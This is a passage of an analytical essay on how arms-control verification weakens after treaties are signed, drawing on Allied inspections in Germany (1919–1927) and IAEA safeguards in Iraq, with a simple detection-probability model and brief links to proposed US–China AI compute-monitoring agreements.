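# How arms-control verification weakens after signature: captured inspectors, outdated detection methods, and what this means for AI treaties

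## How treaties are verified and how verification can weaken

Arms-control verification is the process of judging whether the parties to an arms agreement are keeping it. Such agreements have limited battleships, banned chemical weapons and cut the number of nuclear missiles, but a government can sign any of them and then cheat in secret. Verification makes cheating less attractive by making it more likely to be discovered.

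Negotiators settle most inspection rules before a treaty is signed, but the treaty may last for decades. In that time, inspectors can start serving someone's interests instead of checking compliance, and their methods can fall behind the technology they have to check. This history, which starts with the Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919, is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. His warnings about such an agreement come from arms control.

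### Monitoring, judging and the tools for both

Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, separates two activities that people often run together. Monitoring is the gathering of information about what a party does. Verification is the judgment, which governments make at the political level, about whether that party complies. A satellite photograph of a new radar is monitoring, and a government's finding that the radar breaks a treaty is verification. (Ifft, who served on several American negotiating teams, then uses the two words interchangeably, as many practitioners do.)

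Treaties differ in who judges compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that, under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each government analysed the data itself and took its complaints to a joint commission. Treaties with many members often have a standing inspectorate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material. Even then, governments make the final judgement, according to *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), an expert panel's report published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

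Verification is expected to detect militarily significant violations early enough for a response, not to catch every violation. American and Soviet negotiators had this aim, and the UN panel set a similar standard. Verification fails if it detects a violation only after the weapon is ready, even if the evidence is perfect.

Monitoring usually begins with declarations, in which each party lists what it has and where, then sends notifications when something changes. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides had exchanged over 3,000 notifications by January 2014. States also monitor each other through national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. These don't require the other side's permission, but parties can make them more effective by agreeing to display weapons in the open on request or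 to leave the radio data from missile tests unencrypted. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under the agreement's rules. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

These tools work best together. An inspector who brings the host country's own list to a missile base can count the missiles and immediately see whether the total matches. Satellites can watch the base between visits.

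These methods suit declared activity. If a state fails to declare a weapon or plant that it should have, the item is on no list, and Ifft ranks finding it among the hardest tasks in verification, especially if it is small. Outsiders and accidents have often revealed undeclared activity instead. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, a leak that killed people nearby exposed Soviet anthrax production, and Iraq's hidden nuclear programme came to light only after it lost a war in 1991.

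Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and records the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons, show how large the gap can be between inspectors' rights and their conclusions. The IAEA defines a comprehensive safeguards agreement as one that covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. An additional protocol, based on a model the agency's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024, 137 states had both in force, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This "broader conclusion" includes a finding of no sign of undeclared material or activities, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace. For 61 others, the agency could vouch only for declared material because it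 was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. This is not evidence that the 61 were hiding anything, but it means that inspectors had yet to reach the broader conclusion for close to half of the states where they had the wider rights.

Many agreements allow challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit an undeclared site on suspicion of a violation. Ifft thinks they may be the most effective tool against hidden weapons, but when he wrote, no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested one.

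### Why inspectors start with limited rights

Inspectors would be more likely to find hidden sites if they could go anywhere at any time, but states seldom agree to this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to what they call the transparency–security trade-off. The access that proves a base holds no banned weapons also shows inspectors how to attack the base, or how weak the host is in other respects.

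Their model has two states, one that could arm and one that watches it. Let τ be the chance that the watcher detects a secret attempt to arm in a given period, and λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. The attempt costs k. G is what the cheater gains from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting, and δ discounts future payoffs. In slightly simplified notation, a deal can deter secret cheating only if

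δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that his cheating becomes known, either because the new weapons appear or because the watcher catches him first. The right side is his expected gain from cheating. The faster and more decisive the weapon, the higher τ has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

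If spies and satellites already provide enough transparency (τ), the parties can do without inspections. If not, the arming state has to admit inspectors, but the state monitoring it must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If verification requires more access than this security limit allows, no deal is possible.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing in British protection. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections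 for what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at one missile plant that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The same bargaining took place in the 1963 test-ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, Daley writes, because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley expects a similar problem with AI, where each increase in assurance may expose something of strategic value. Chips that prove cryptographically how their owner used them, without disclosing the training process,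 might reduce that exposure.

In the model, a deal always follows if the trade-off disappears, which seems too strong. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are seriously open to a bargain. The documents are also uneven, with British and American files giving a fuller picture than Soviet ones. But the trade-off is a convincing account of why inspectors get the particular rights they do, rather than of why states negotiate in the first place.

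It also explains why decay is dangerous. In the model, a given level of access always yields the same τ, but in practice τ can fall while the agreed access stays the same. If negotiators gave away as little access as they could, the regime has little margin for such a fall, and asking for more access reopens the argument about secrets.

### Capture and obsolescence

Verification decay is a decline, after a treaty is signed, in the chance that inspectors or instruments will detect a violation and that someone will report it in time. It can start with the people who verify the treaty or with the methods they use.

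Inspector capture means that inspectors, or the organisation that employs them, serve the inspected party, a sponsoring state or the organisation's own interests instead of the treaty. The inspected party has regular opportunities to influence inspectors because it provides their escorts, controls their working conditions and may have a say in who is sent. The IAEA's 1961 rules included a procedure for designating inspectors to each state. If a government can reject inspectors, it can use that power to keep out strict ones.

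A sponsoring state captures an inspectorate by using it for its own purposes. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq. Every inspector may still write honest reports, but the host now has a reason to refuse inspections, and the regime loses access.

An inspectorate can also go wrong without outside interference. Its staff may find it easier to report nothing than to risk a working relationship that took years to build, or they may just keep checking the buildings they have always checked. Researchers have studied comparable pressures in experiments on auditors.

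Method obsolescence means that detection methods stop revealing violations because the technology, its scale or the ways to conceal it have changed. New ways to make a weapon are one cause. Ifft notes that inspectors might struggle to find a secret centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, and that a plant using lasers would be even easier to hide.

Growth in the amount of material can also weaken verification, even without new technology. Suppose inspectors can measure the plutonium passing through a plant to within 1%. If the plant handles 100 kg a year, the uncertainty is 1 kg. If it handles 8,000 kg a year, the same instruments leave an uncertainty of 80 kg, which is enough for several bombs.

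A treaty's categories can also stop fitting the weapons they cover. The 1991 START treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to differ visibly from the old one. In 2007 Russia tested an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that Russia and the United States agreed to tell the two missiles apart by a red box on the missile's container. Instruments also age, and a camera that fails for a month breaks the continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where controlled items are. Repairing the camera cannot restore the record for that month.

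Verification can also end because a state refuses access or because the treaty's inspection period expires. The two look similar but need different treatment. Iran refused access when it stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Russia did so in 2023 when it suspended its part in New START's transparency process, according to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. INF inspections, however, ended in May 2001 as the treaty had scheduled, ten years after the two sides had eliminated their missiles.

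Other governments can see a refusal and respond to it. An expiry date is in the treaty from the start, so the parties can negotiate an extension. Decay is harder to notice because inspectors still arrive and still report no violations. These categories can overlap. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, inspections had been over for 13 years, but Podvig and Woolf add that the procedures had been written for the missiles of the 1980s. Continuing the inspections might not have been enough to settle the dispute.

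### A worked example

A small calculation helps to compare these weaknesses. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real treaty. The yearly chance of detection is

P = c × [1 − (1 − d × r)^n]

Here c is coverage, the share of the places and activities where a violation could occur that monitoring can reach. The chance that one visit to the right place reveals a violation is d, the chance that the inspector reports it is r, and n is the number of visits. One visit succeeds with probability d × r, so all n visits fail with probability (1 − d × r)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − d × r)^n, is multiplied by c because visits help only where inspectors can go.

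| Situation | c | d | r | n | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime as signed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Coverage shrinks | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Method becomes outdated | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Reporting fails, different inspector each visit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Reporting fails, same inspector every visit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.27 |

The bottom row needs a different formula. If one person makes all four visits and either always reports or never does, the visits don't give four separate chances of a report, so P = c × r × [1 − (1 − d)^n].

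Doubling the visits to eight raises P from 0.51 to 0.73 with the outdated method and from 0.60 to 0.80 with rotating inspectors. P stays at 0.27 with the single captured inspector. It also stays at 0.40 with shrunken coverage, because P can never exceed c, however many visits there are.

Rotating inspectors helps most when they are unreliable. With reliable inspectors (r = 0.95), sending the same person on all four visits lowers the chance of detection only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.85. When r is 0.3, rotation more than doubles the chance of detection. This holds only if the failure to report differs from person to person. If head office suppresses the reports, rotation makes no difference.

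Outdated methods can fail in the same all-or-nothing way. The 0.51 in the table assumes that each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of success. If the instruments instead always detect one type of violation in five and always miss the other four, P is only about 0.18, and extra visits again add almost nothing.

The formula also overstates the value of coverage, because it assumes that violations happen at random sites. A government that knows which tenth of its sites the inspectors cannot reach will cheat there, so a coverage of 0.9 may be worth very little.

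## Allied inspectors in Germany, 1919 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000. It banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons. It also abolished conscription and the Great General Staff, the officers who had planned Germany's wars. The Allies stationed inspectors in Germany to check compliance.

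On paper these inspectors had extraordinary rights. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, call their access unprecedented, because Article 205 let them go anywhere in Germany as often as they thought desirable. States seldom concede so much, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, but Germany had just lost a war and had no part in the negotiations. (UN inspectors got similar rights in Iraq after its defeat in 1991.)

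There were three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, navy and air force. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which dealt with the army, lasted longest. Its first president, the French general Charles Nollet, put its staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men (Burns and Urquidi, *Disarmament in Perspective*, 1968). The air commission started with 258 officers but had 70 by August 1921, when the naval commission still had 236. Burns and Urquidi, who wrote their study for the American government's arms control agency, think this was too few for the work.

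Inspectors had broad access, but their mandate covered only the clauses with a deadline, about half of the military terms. The Allies expected them to finish within months. Permanent prohibitions, such as those on importing arms or making tanks, had no deadline, and nobody was sure who should supervise them.

The inspectors could not punish anyone either. They reported violations to the Conference of Ambassadors, a weekly meeting of Allied ambassadors in Paris. The heads of the Allied governments made the major decisions themselves. A military committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch advised the ambassadors and usually supported the French government's position.

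### Obstruction and early success

The Allies required Germany to set up a liaison committee to coordinate the inspections. Its first head was a Prussian general who strongly opposed the treaty. Liaison officers delayed visits by claiming that a crowd might attack the inspectors, or said they needed permission from their superiors. Sometimes the escort failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. In January 1921 the naval commission complained that obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of war material.

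The Germans nearly always knew about the inspectors' surprise visits in advance. Each Allied officer had a German chauffeur, according to *Momentous Transition*, Time's report on the end of the Military Commission. This probably made the visits harder to keep secret.

A less visible problem was that the inspectors had no reliable starting figure for Germany's weapons. The treaty took effect almost seven months after Germany signed it, and in that time hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. Germany also claimed to have destroyed other weapons with no Allied witnesses present. Although the inspectors could count the weapons they destroyed themselves, they therefore could not work out how many were left.

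Even so, by August 1921 Foch's committee had accepted that the German army was down to 100,000 men and that Germany had destroyed the designated arms. By 1924 the inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them to keep working. Allied engineers found about twice as many arms facilities as the German authorities had reported, so the inspectors were good at finding undeclared sites.

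Allied threats brought about much of Germany's disarmament. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, unless Germany met its disarmament and reparations obligations. Germany agreed, and by the autumn it had carried out most of the remaining terms.

### The Ruhr and the general inspection

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany then refused to work with French or Belgian inspectors. The Allied commissions made three visits without them in 1923, but then the British declined to continue without their colleagues. Normal inspections did not resume for almost two years.

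The Allies bargained for months to get their inspectors back in. Germany argued that it had effectively disarmed and that the League of Nations could handle the rest. The Allies agreed to limit the next inspection to five complaints they had made in September 1922, which concerned the police, arms factories, surplus weapons, records of wartime stocks, and laws on conscription and the arms trade. Germany accepted on 30 June 1924, hoping that this "general inspection" would be the last, but the Allies refused to promise that.

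The inspection began on 8 September, and the inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks. On 5 January 1925 the Allies announced that Germany had:

- rebuilt the General Staff under another name
- recruited and trained short-term soldiers
- left numerous factories unconverted
- kept surplus war material
- failed to remove the police's military character
- not taken the legal and administrative steps the Allies had demanded.

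The General Staff and the short-term soldiers had not been on the 1922 list, so the inspectors had found new violations as well as old ones.

But the Allies gave no specific examples, and Germany reasonably complained that it couldn't answer such general charges. The Allies took until June to produce a detailed list, with thirteen violations and several dozen specific charges, partly because compiling the evidence was slow and partly because the governments were arguing about what to do with it. France wanted to keep troops in the northern Rhineland, which the Allies were due to leave that January, until Germany had met every term, while Britain wanted to leave once there was enough progress.

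Relations improved in October 1925, when Germany and its former enemies agreed on the Locarno Pact, a security treaty for western Europe, and the arms maker Krupp at last began demolishing its great gun plants. Foch's committee reported in November that disputes remained over the General Staff, the police and secret military associations. The Allies withdrew their troops from the northern Rhineland by the end of January 1926 without settling these disputes.

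That year the inspectors found that Germany was modernising fortresses on its eastern border, and by October the complaints about short-term soldiers had returned. But Britain was impatient to finish, and the Allies dissolved the Military Commission on 31 January 1927. They settled the fortress dispute the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, or the day after, according to Burns and Urquidi. The Allies had wanted 88 works demolished but secured the demolition of only 28. Germany refused to admit an inspection team but accepted individual Allied experts, who confirmed the demolition by mid-1927.

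### Weapons work abroad

The inspectors' right to visit any point in Germany did not extend to Russia. German officers were in contact with Soviet representatives by 1921, and in March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in Russia. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers later trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk, where every German aircraft manufacturer tested its prototypes. In the late 1920s the two armies also set up a tank testing site at Kazan. Other projects did badly, including a poison gas plant near Samara that closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were holding back information.

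German firms also worked in neutral countries. Krupp developed artillery in Sweden and set up a front company in the Netherlands in 1922 to design submarines.

Much of the weapons work that German companies moved abroad was legal. The treaty didn't explicitly forbid them to make weapons in other countries. It did ban importing weapons into Germany, so the artillery shells that Krupp made in Russia and shipped home were a violation. Moving work abroad reduced the share of German weapons work that inspectors could check, and more visits inside Germany could not make up for that.

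### Capture, outdated methods or tired governments?

The Allied inspectors do not appear to have been captured, although Germany had many chances to capture them because it supplied their escorts and drivers. The best candidate for capture is Francis Bingham, the British general in charge of the subcommission on armaments. In June 1920 he reported that he could find no definite violation of the disarmament clauses apart from some guns made at Essen, and he thought the German government and people were anxious to comply. But the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, held the same view, so Bingham's opinion may not have been a result of German influence. Bingham's colleagues on the fortifications subcommission reported "passive obstruction" that same month, and J. H. Morgan, another British officer, pursued even the smallest discrepancies and repeatedly clashed with Bingham. The inspectors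 also reported new violations after the 1924 inspection.

Burns and Urquidi are too generous in concluding that no important evasion escaped the inspectors. They acknowledge that the Allies remained unaware of Germany's early dealings with the Soviet Union, and that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians to find. Koch and colleagues name other secrets that the Allies missed, including tanks that Krupp's engineers designed from 1925 and called tractors.

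Outdated methods explain some of these failures. Bingham admitted that the machinery for making sporting and military rifles was practically the same, and nitrogen compounds could go into fertiliser or gunpowder. Civil aviation gave cover for training military pilots, especially after the airline Lufthansa was founded in 1926. But most of these difficulties existed when the inspections began, so they can't explain why the inspections weakened later. The move abroad reduced what inspectors could see, but the Allies closed the commission for reasons other than a lack of new violations.

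The Allies closed their inspection commission in Germany while it was still finding violations. When they received reports of German defaults in 1921, they issued a joint threat, and Germany complied. In 1926 they had the same legal rights and a new list of violations, but they negotiated the commission's withdrawal. That December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, told parliament at length about the army's evasions, including its cooperation with the Soviet Union. According to Koch and colleagues, only the Soviet cooperation was new to the Allies. The commission closed as planned in January 1927.

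The sponsoring governments' loss of interest is therefore the best explanation, and it can weaken verification without inspector capture or outdated methods. Even if the inspectors are honest and their methods adequate, governments that no longer want to act on the findings will answer reports slowly, accept partial compliance and eventually bring the inspectors home, which makes the next violation less likely to be detected.

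Koch and colleagues blame "enforcement fatigue" and wishful thinking, but Britain could also defend its leniency. Many British officials thought the treaty too harsh, and Germany was still weak. In February 1927 General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army had about 350,000 illegal rifles and 12,000 machine guns, but only enough ammunition for one day of battle. Three years later the head of the British army still did not consider the German army a threat to peace. If verification only has to catch militarily significant violations, the British could argue that it had succeeded.

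Whether Germany's violations were significant depends on whether significance means the weapons a country has now or how quickly it could build more. Koch and colleagues take the second view, arguing that the pilots, tank designs and trained officers mattered because they gave Hitler a foundation for rapid rearmament after 1933. The historian Berenice Carroll, cited by Burns and Urquidi, found no significant rise in the general level of rearmament after the inspectors left, while Koch and colleagues describe faster research and the return of Krupp's secret design office to Essen. Both accounts could be right, since a design office can make great progress without adding many guns to the army's stocks.

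### The League's right to investigate

The Allies had never meant the commissions to be permanent. Under Article 213, the League of Nations could investigate German disarmament after the commissions left. This power was supposed to preserve a check on the permanent prohibitions and let inspectors return if Germany began to rearm.

The League had no inspectors in place, however, and members first had to agree on how to use its right to inspect. France wanted a permanent control arrangement in the Rhineland. Germany and Britain objected, and the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, gave up the demand in late 1926. The League never carried out an inspection in Germany, and no government asked for one.

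When Foch sent new complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, the British representative refused to join any protest because disarmament was now the League's business under Article 213. The conference had ended by 1931, so complaints could no longer go there either.

Governments could still find violations without inspectors. Foch's staff spotted one firm advertising military aircraft in its catalogue, and a British staff report on Germany in 1929 covered eight types of violation. Burns and Urquidi conclude that military attachés and intelligence services were as effective as the commissions had been. But governments could not easily use secret intelligence as public proof.

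This became a problem in August 1933, when France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The War Office agreed with about 90% of the evidence, but the Foreign Office avoided replying officially. The foreign secretary, John Simon, first said that a reply might disrupt disarmament talks in Geneva, then that Britain's sources were too secret to use as proof of the charges. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the case to the League would bring the two countries into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped the matter.

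An inspectorate could have given France evidence to use in public, but Britain might still have refused to support France. The Foreign Office admitted three months later that it had been inclined to take German violations for granted. Even then, it proposed legalising Germany's illegal weapons in return for temporary limits. France and Germany rejected the idea, and in March 1935 Hitler openly repudiated the treaty's limits on his army and air force.

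## Nuclear safeguards that checked only what states declared, 1957 to 1991

The IAEA was a permanent organisation with narrow access, unlike the Allied inspectors in Germany, who had sweeping access for a few years. From its founding in 1957, it sent inspectors mainly to places that governments had declared to it. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that the country had run a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a research centre the IAEA already visited.

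Iraq had joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. Each of these states signs its own agreement with the IAEA, based on a 1971 model known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which contains the model text, gives the agency the right and the obligation to safeguard all nuclear material in peaceful use, though people later argued about what "all" meant.

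### How the accounts worked

Safeguards under the model resemble a financial audit. The state keeps the books on its nuclear material and the IAEA checks them. Each facility has one or more "material balance areas", zones where inspectors can track everything that enters and leaves. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the books yield one figure for each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

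Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 109 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, it may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA's formal conclusion for each area is the amount unaccounted for, with its margin of error.

The model treats accountancy as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as complementary. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. A camera records what happens between visits. Inspectors can attach seals or install their own equipment only where the state has agreed to it.

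The IAEA also had to decide how much missing material mattered and how quickly it had to notice. A "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). "Detection time" is the maximum time allowed between a diversion and its discovery. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable*, the goal is one month for unirradiated material that could go directly into a weapon.

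Mines and ore-processing plants were exempt from safeguards. States had to report certain exports and imports of uranium concentrate, but full safeguards began only when the uranium was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

The IAEA also needed the inspected state's consent for each inspector. If the state objected, the agency had to propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that impeded inspections would go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

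### Richter's testimony on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Tamuz-1 (also known as Osirak), a French-built research reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Twelve days later Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that safeguards could not have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium for bombs (*The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981).

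Richter asked the senators to imagine inspecting Iraq. They would need a Soviet or Hungarian passport, since only inspectors from those countries had worked there since 1976. They would give several weeks' notice and apply for a visa, and Iraq might ask them to come later. At the reactor they would compare the IAEA's list of fuel with the operator's, then test any fresh fuel with a meter to check that it wasn't a dummy. Once the reactor was running, they could look into the pool for the blue glow of radioactive fuel.

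Inspectors could not enter the neighbouring buildings, where Italy had supplied "hot cells" (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) and equipment for making fuel. They also had no right to ask about 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Portugal. Richter feared that Iraq would turn this uranium into targets, place them in or around the reactor core to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium next door. Because inspectors came only three times a year, Iraq could remove the targets days before the next visit. He thought the reactor could make up to 24 kg of plutonium a year. He said the hardest part of the job was to "prepare yourself mentally to ignore the many signs" of secret work nearby.

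Later that year, Gruemm, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, defended the agency in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He pointed out that Richter had never been to Iraq. He put the reactor's maximum output at one or two significant quantities a year (8 to 16 kg), and only if Iraq inserted 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel and surrounded the core with more. Anyone looking into the pool would have seen them. The reactor would also have used several full loads of French fuel a year, which would have alerted both France and the IAEA.

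Gruemm also defended the number of visits, noting that Iraq held only about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, less than half a significant quantity, and that the reactor had not started. The IAEA intended to visit every two weeks once Iraq had more than a significant quantity of fresh fuel, and to add cameras later. According to a written American reply to Richter, Iraq's agreement also allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year at each of the two French reactors, with some unannounced visits. The IAEA had seen this reply before the Senate committee printed it.

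Gruemm's case about the reactor is persuasive, but his answer about the neighbouring buildings is weaker. He wrote that they would have come under safeguards when nuclear material first entered them, though the IAEA would usually have relied on Iraq to report this. He also compared inspectors to airport guards, who treat every passenger as a possible carrier of weapons, but the comparison holds only for material and sites that a state has declared.

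The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, was equally confident. He said that any secret work at the reactor "would be detected with very high probability", according to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated*.

### Promotion, nationality and habit

Critics have suggested several ways in which the IAEA could have become too close to the governments it inspected. One is that it had to promote nuclear energy as well as inspect it. Its statute directs it to expand the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints a 1960s safeguards document acknowledging that this technology is "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. An organisation that wants countries to build reactors has a reason not to accuse those countries of violations. Under the model agreement,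 inspections also had to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development.

This motive is plausible, but Richter didn't describe any order from the promotional side of the IAEA to go easy on Iraq. He blamed the governments that had given inspectors narrow rights, and the countries that had sold Iraq the technology and then used safeguards as an excuse.

His evidence on nationality is more specific. He argued that an inspector from a country friendly to Iraq would have to consider how a critical report might affect relations between the two governments. The American reply called collusion extremely unlikely because IAEA inspectors were well motivated and came from a mix of countries. That may have been true of the inspectorate as a whole, but the inspectors who worked in Iraq between 1976 and 1981 came from two allied communist states.

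Even so, an American or Swedish inspector would have had access to the same sites and counted the same fuel. In the earlier formula, Iraq's choice of inspectors could lower r, the chance that someone reports a violation, but the list of declared facilities limited c, the share of possible sites that anyone could check.

Habit probably did more to keep the inspectors within those limits. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) describes an unwritten rule at the IAEA that inspectors should not look for undeclared material. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the safeguards department, traced the rule to the 1970 negotiations on the model agreement. He recalled that governments discussed whether inspections should also detect undeclared facilities and concluded that "looking for clandestine activities was out of the question". The IAEA designed its inspections accordingly.

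Recruitment and training reinforced the rule that inspectors checked only what states declared. Member states essentially nominated the inspectors, and the IAEA did not select them for investigative skill. In the early years, inspectors had little training and headquarters filed their reports carelessly. The engineers among them found it more satisfying to measure real material than to speculate about material that might not exist. Staff also could not officially use foreign intelligence, press reports or outside groups' findings in safeguards decisions, which ruled out much of the information that might have led them to a hidden plant.

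Findlay thinks the word "diversion" may also have misled people, because it suggests moving declared material away from its proper use. But a state can mine its own uranium and enrich it in an undeclared plant, in which case no declared material is missing.

Over time, new staff took for granted that safeguards covered only declared material. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she was surprised to find that even its legal office assumed this. Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, once asked his director why inspectors checked declared material when nobody would divert it. The director tapped him on the head and told him that he would eventually understand. In 1993 Rich Hooper, who had helped to create the model agreement, spent a couple of weeks with the IAEA veteran David Fischer trying to find out how the limit had arisen, and concluded that there was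 no answer.

Many of these accounts are recollections, and people may remember their doubts more clearly after a failure. But Richter described the same limit in 1981, ten years before the discoveries in Iraq. Some safeguards staff also suspected that if they found a violation, member states or their own leadership would press them to ignore it or delay reporting it.

This restraint partly fits the definition of inspector capture, since it suited the inspected governments and spared the IAEA arguments with them. But governments had chosen the limit before the first inspection under the model agreement. Verification weakened later, when the staff forgot that the text gave them more authority than they were using.

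### What inspectors found in 1991

After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear activities. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 dealt mainly with Tuwaitha, according to a UN report on the first inspections. This time the IAEA could also inspect undeclared sites, which a new UN commission, UNSCOM, selected.

In June Iraqi authorities refused the second inspection team entry to several sites, the IAEA Bulletin (1992) recorded. They also removed equipment after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. The team had photographs of some of this equipment. By the end of the mission it had concluded that Iraq was running an undeclared enrichment programme using electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), the IAEA reported that year.

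Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) uses large magnets to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium. The lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly than the heavier uranium-238, so collectors can catch the two separately. The United States used this method in its wartime bomb project and later abandoned it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq had EMIS sites at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and sites for developing and producing the weapon itself at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa.

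According to another United Nations report, Tarmiya had not reached full capacity, but inspectors judged that Iraq could already make roughly enough uranium feed to run it at that level. Iraq was also working on centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning a gas, and inspectors later found equipment for making them. The centrifuge programme was less advanced. The IAEA concluded, in findings published by the Acronym Institute, that Iraq had made feed for EMIS in industrial quantities but apparently made feed for centrifuges only on a laboratory scale. The IAEA saw no sign that Iraq had succeeded in making a nuclear weapon.

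Tuwaitha was the most embarrassing site for the IAEA because the EMIS work there took place at the same research centre where inspectors came to count reactor fuel. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were separate complexes that inspectors visiting the declared reactors had no reason to see.

Iraq had also broken the rules inside inspected facilities. Australia's delegate told the IAEA's General Conference in 1991 that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium in safeguarded facilities, according to the IAEA record of the meeting. Inspectors had the right to enter those facilities, so a lack of access alone does not explain the failure. A system designed to detect 8 kg of plutonium would not necessarily catch a small experiment.

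After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium for a weapon from its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war damaged the installations before it could do so. An IAEA document from 1995 reports that Iraq diverted no safeguarded fuel, but that the programme could have shortened the time Iraq needed to demonstrate a nuclear capability. This was the only one of Iraq's schemes that accountancy was well suited to detect, provided that an inspector came in time.

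Both sides of the 1981 argument had concentrated on plutonium from one reactor, but most of what the inspectors uncovered ten years later concerned uranium enrichment, which needed neither Tamuz nor French fuel. Richter was therefore right that the safeguards were weak, although he had worried about the wrong route to a bomb. Gruemm may have been right that Iraq could not have misused the reactor unnoticed, but other governments could infer little from this about the rest of the country.

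### Did the IAEA lack the authority?

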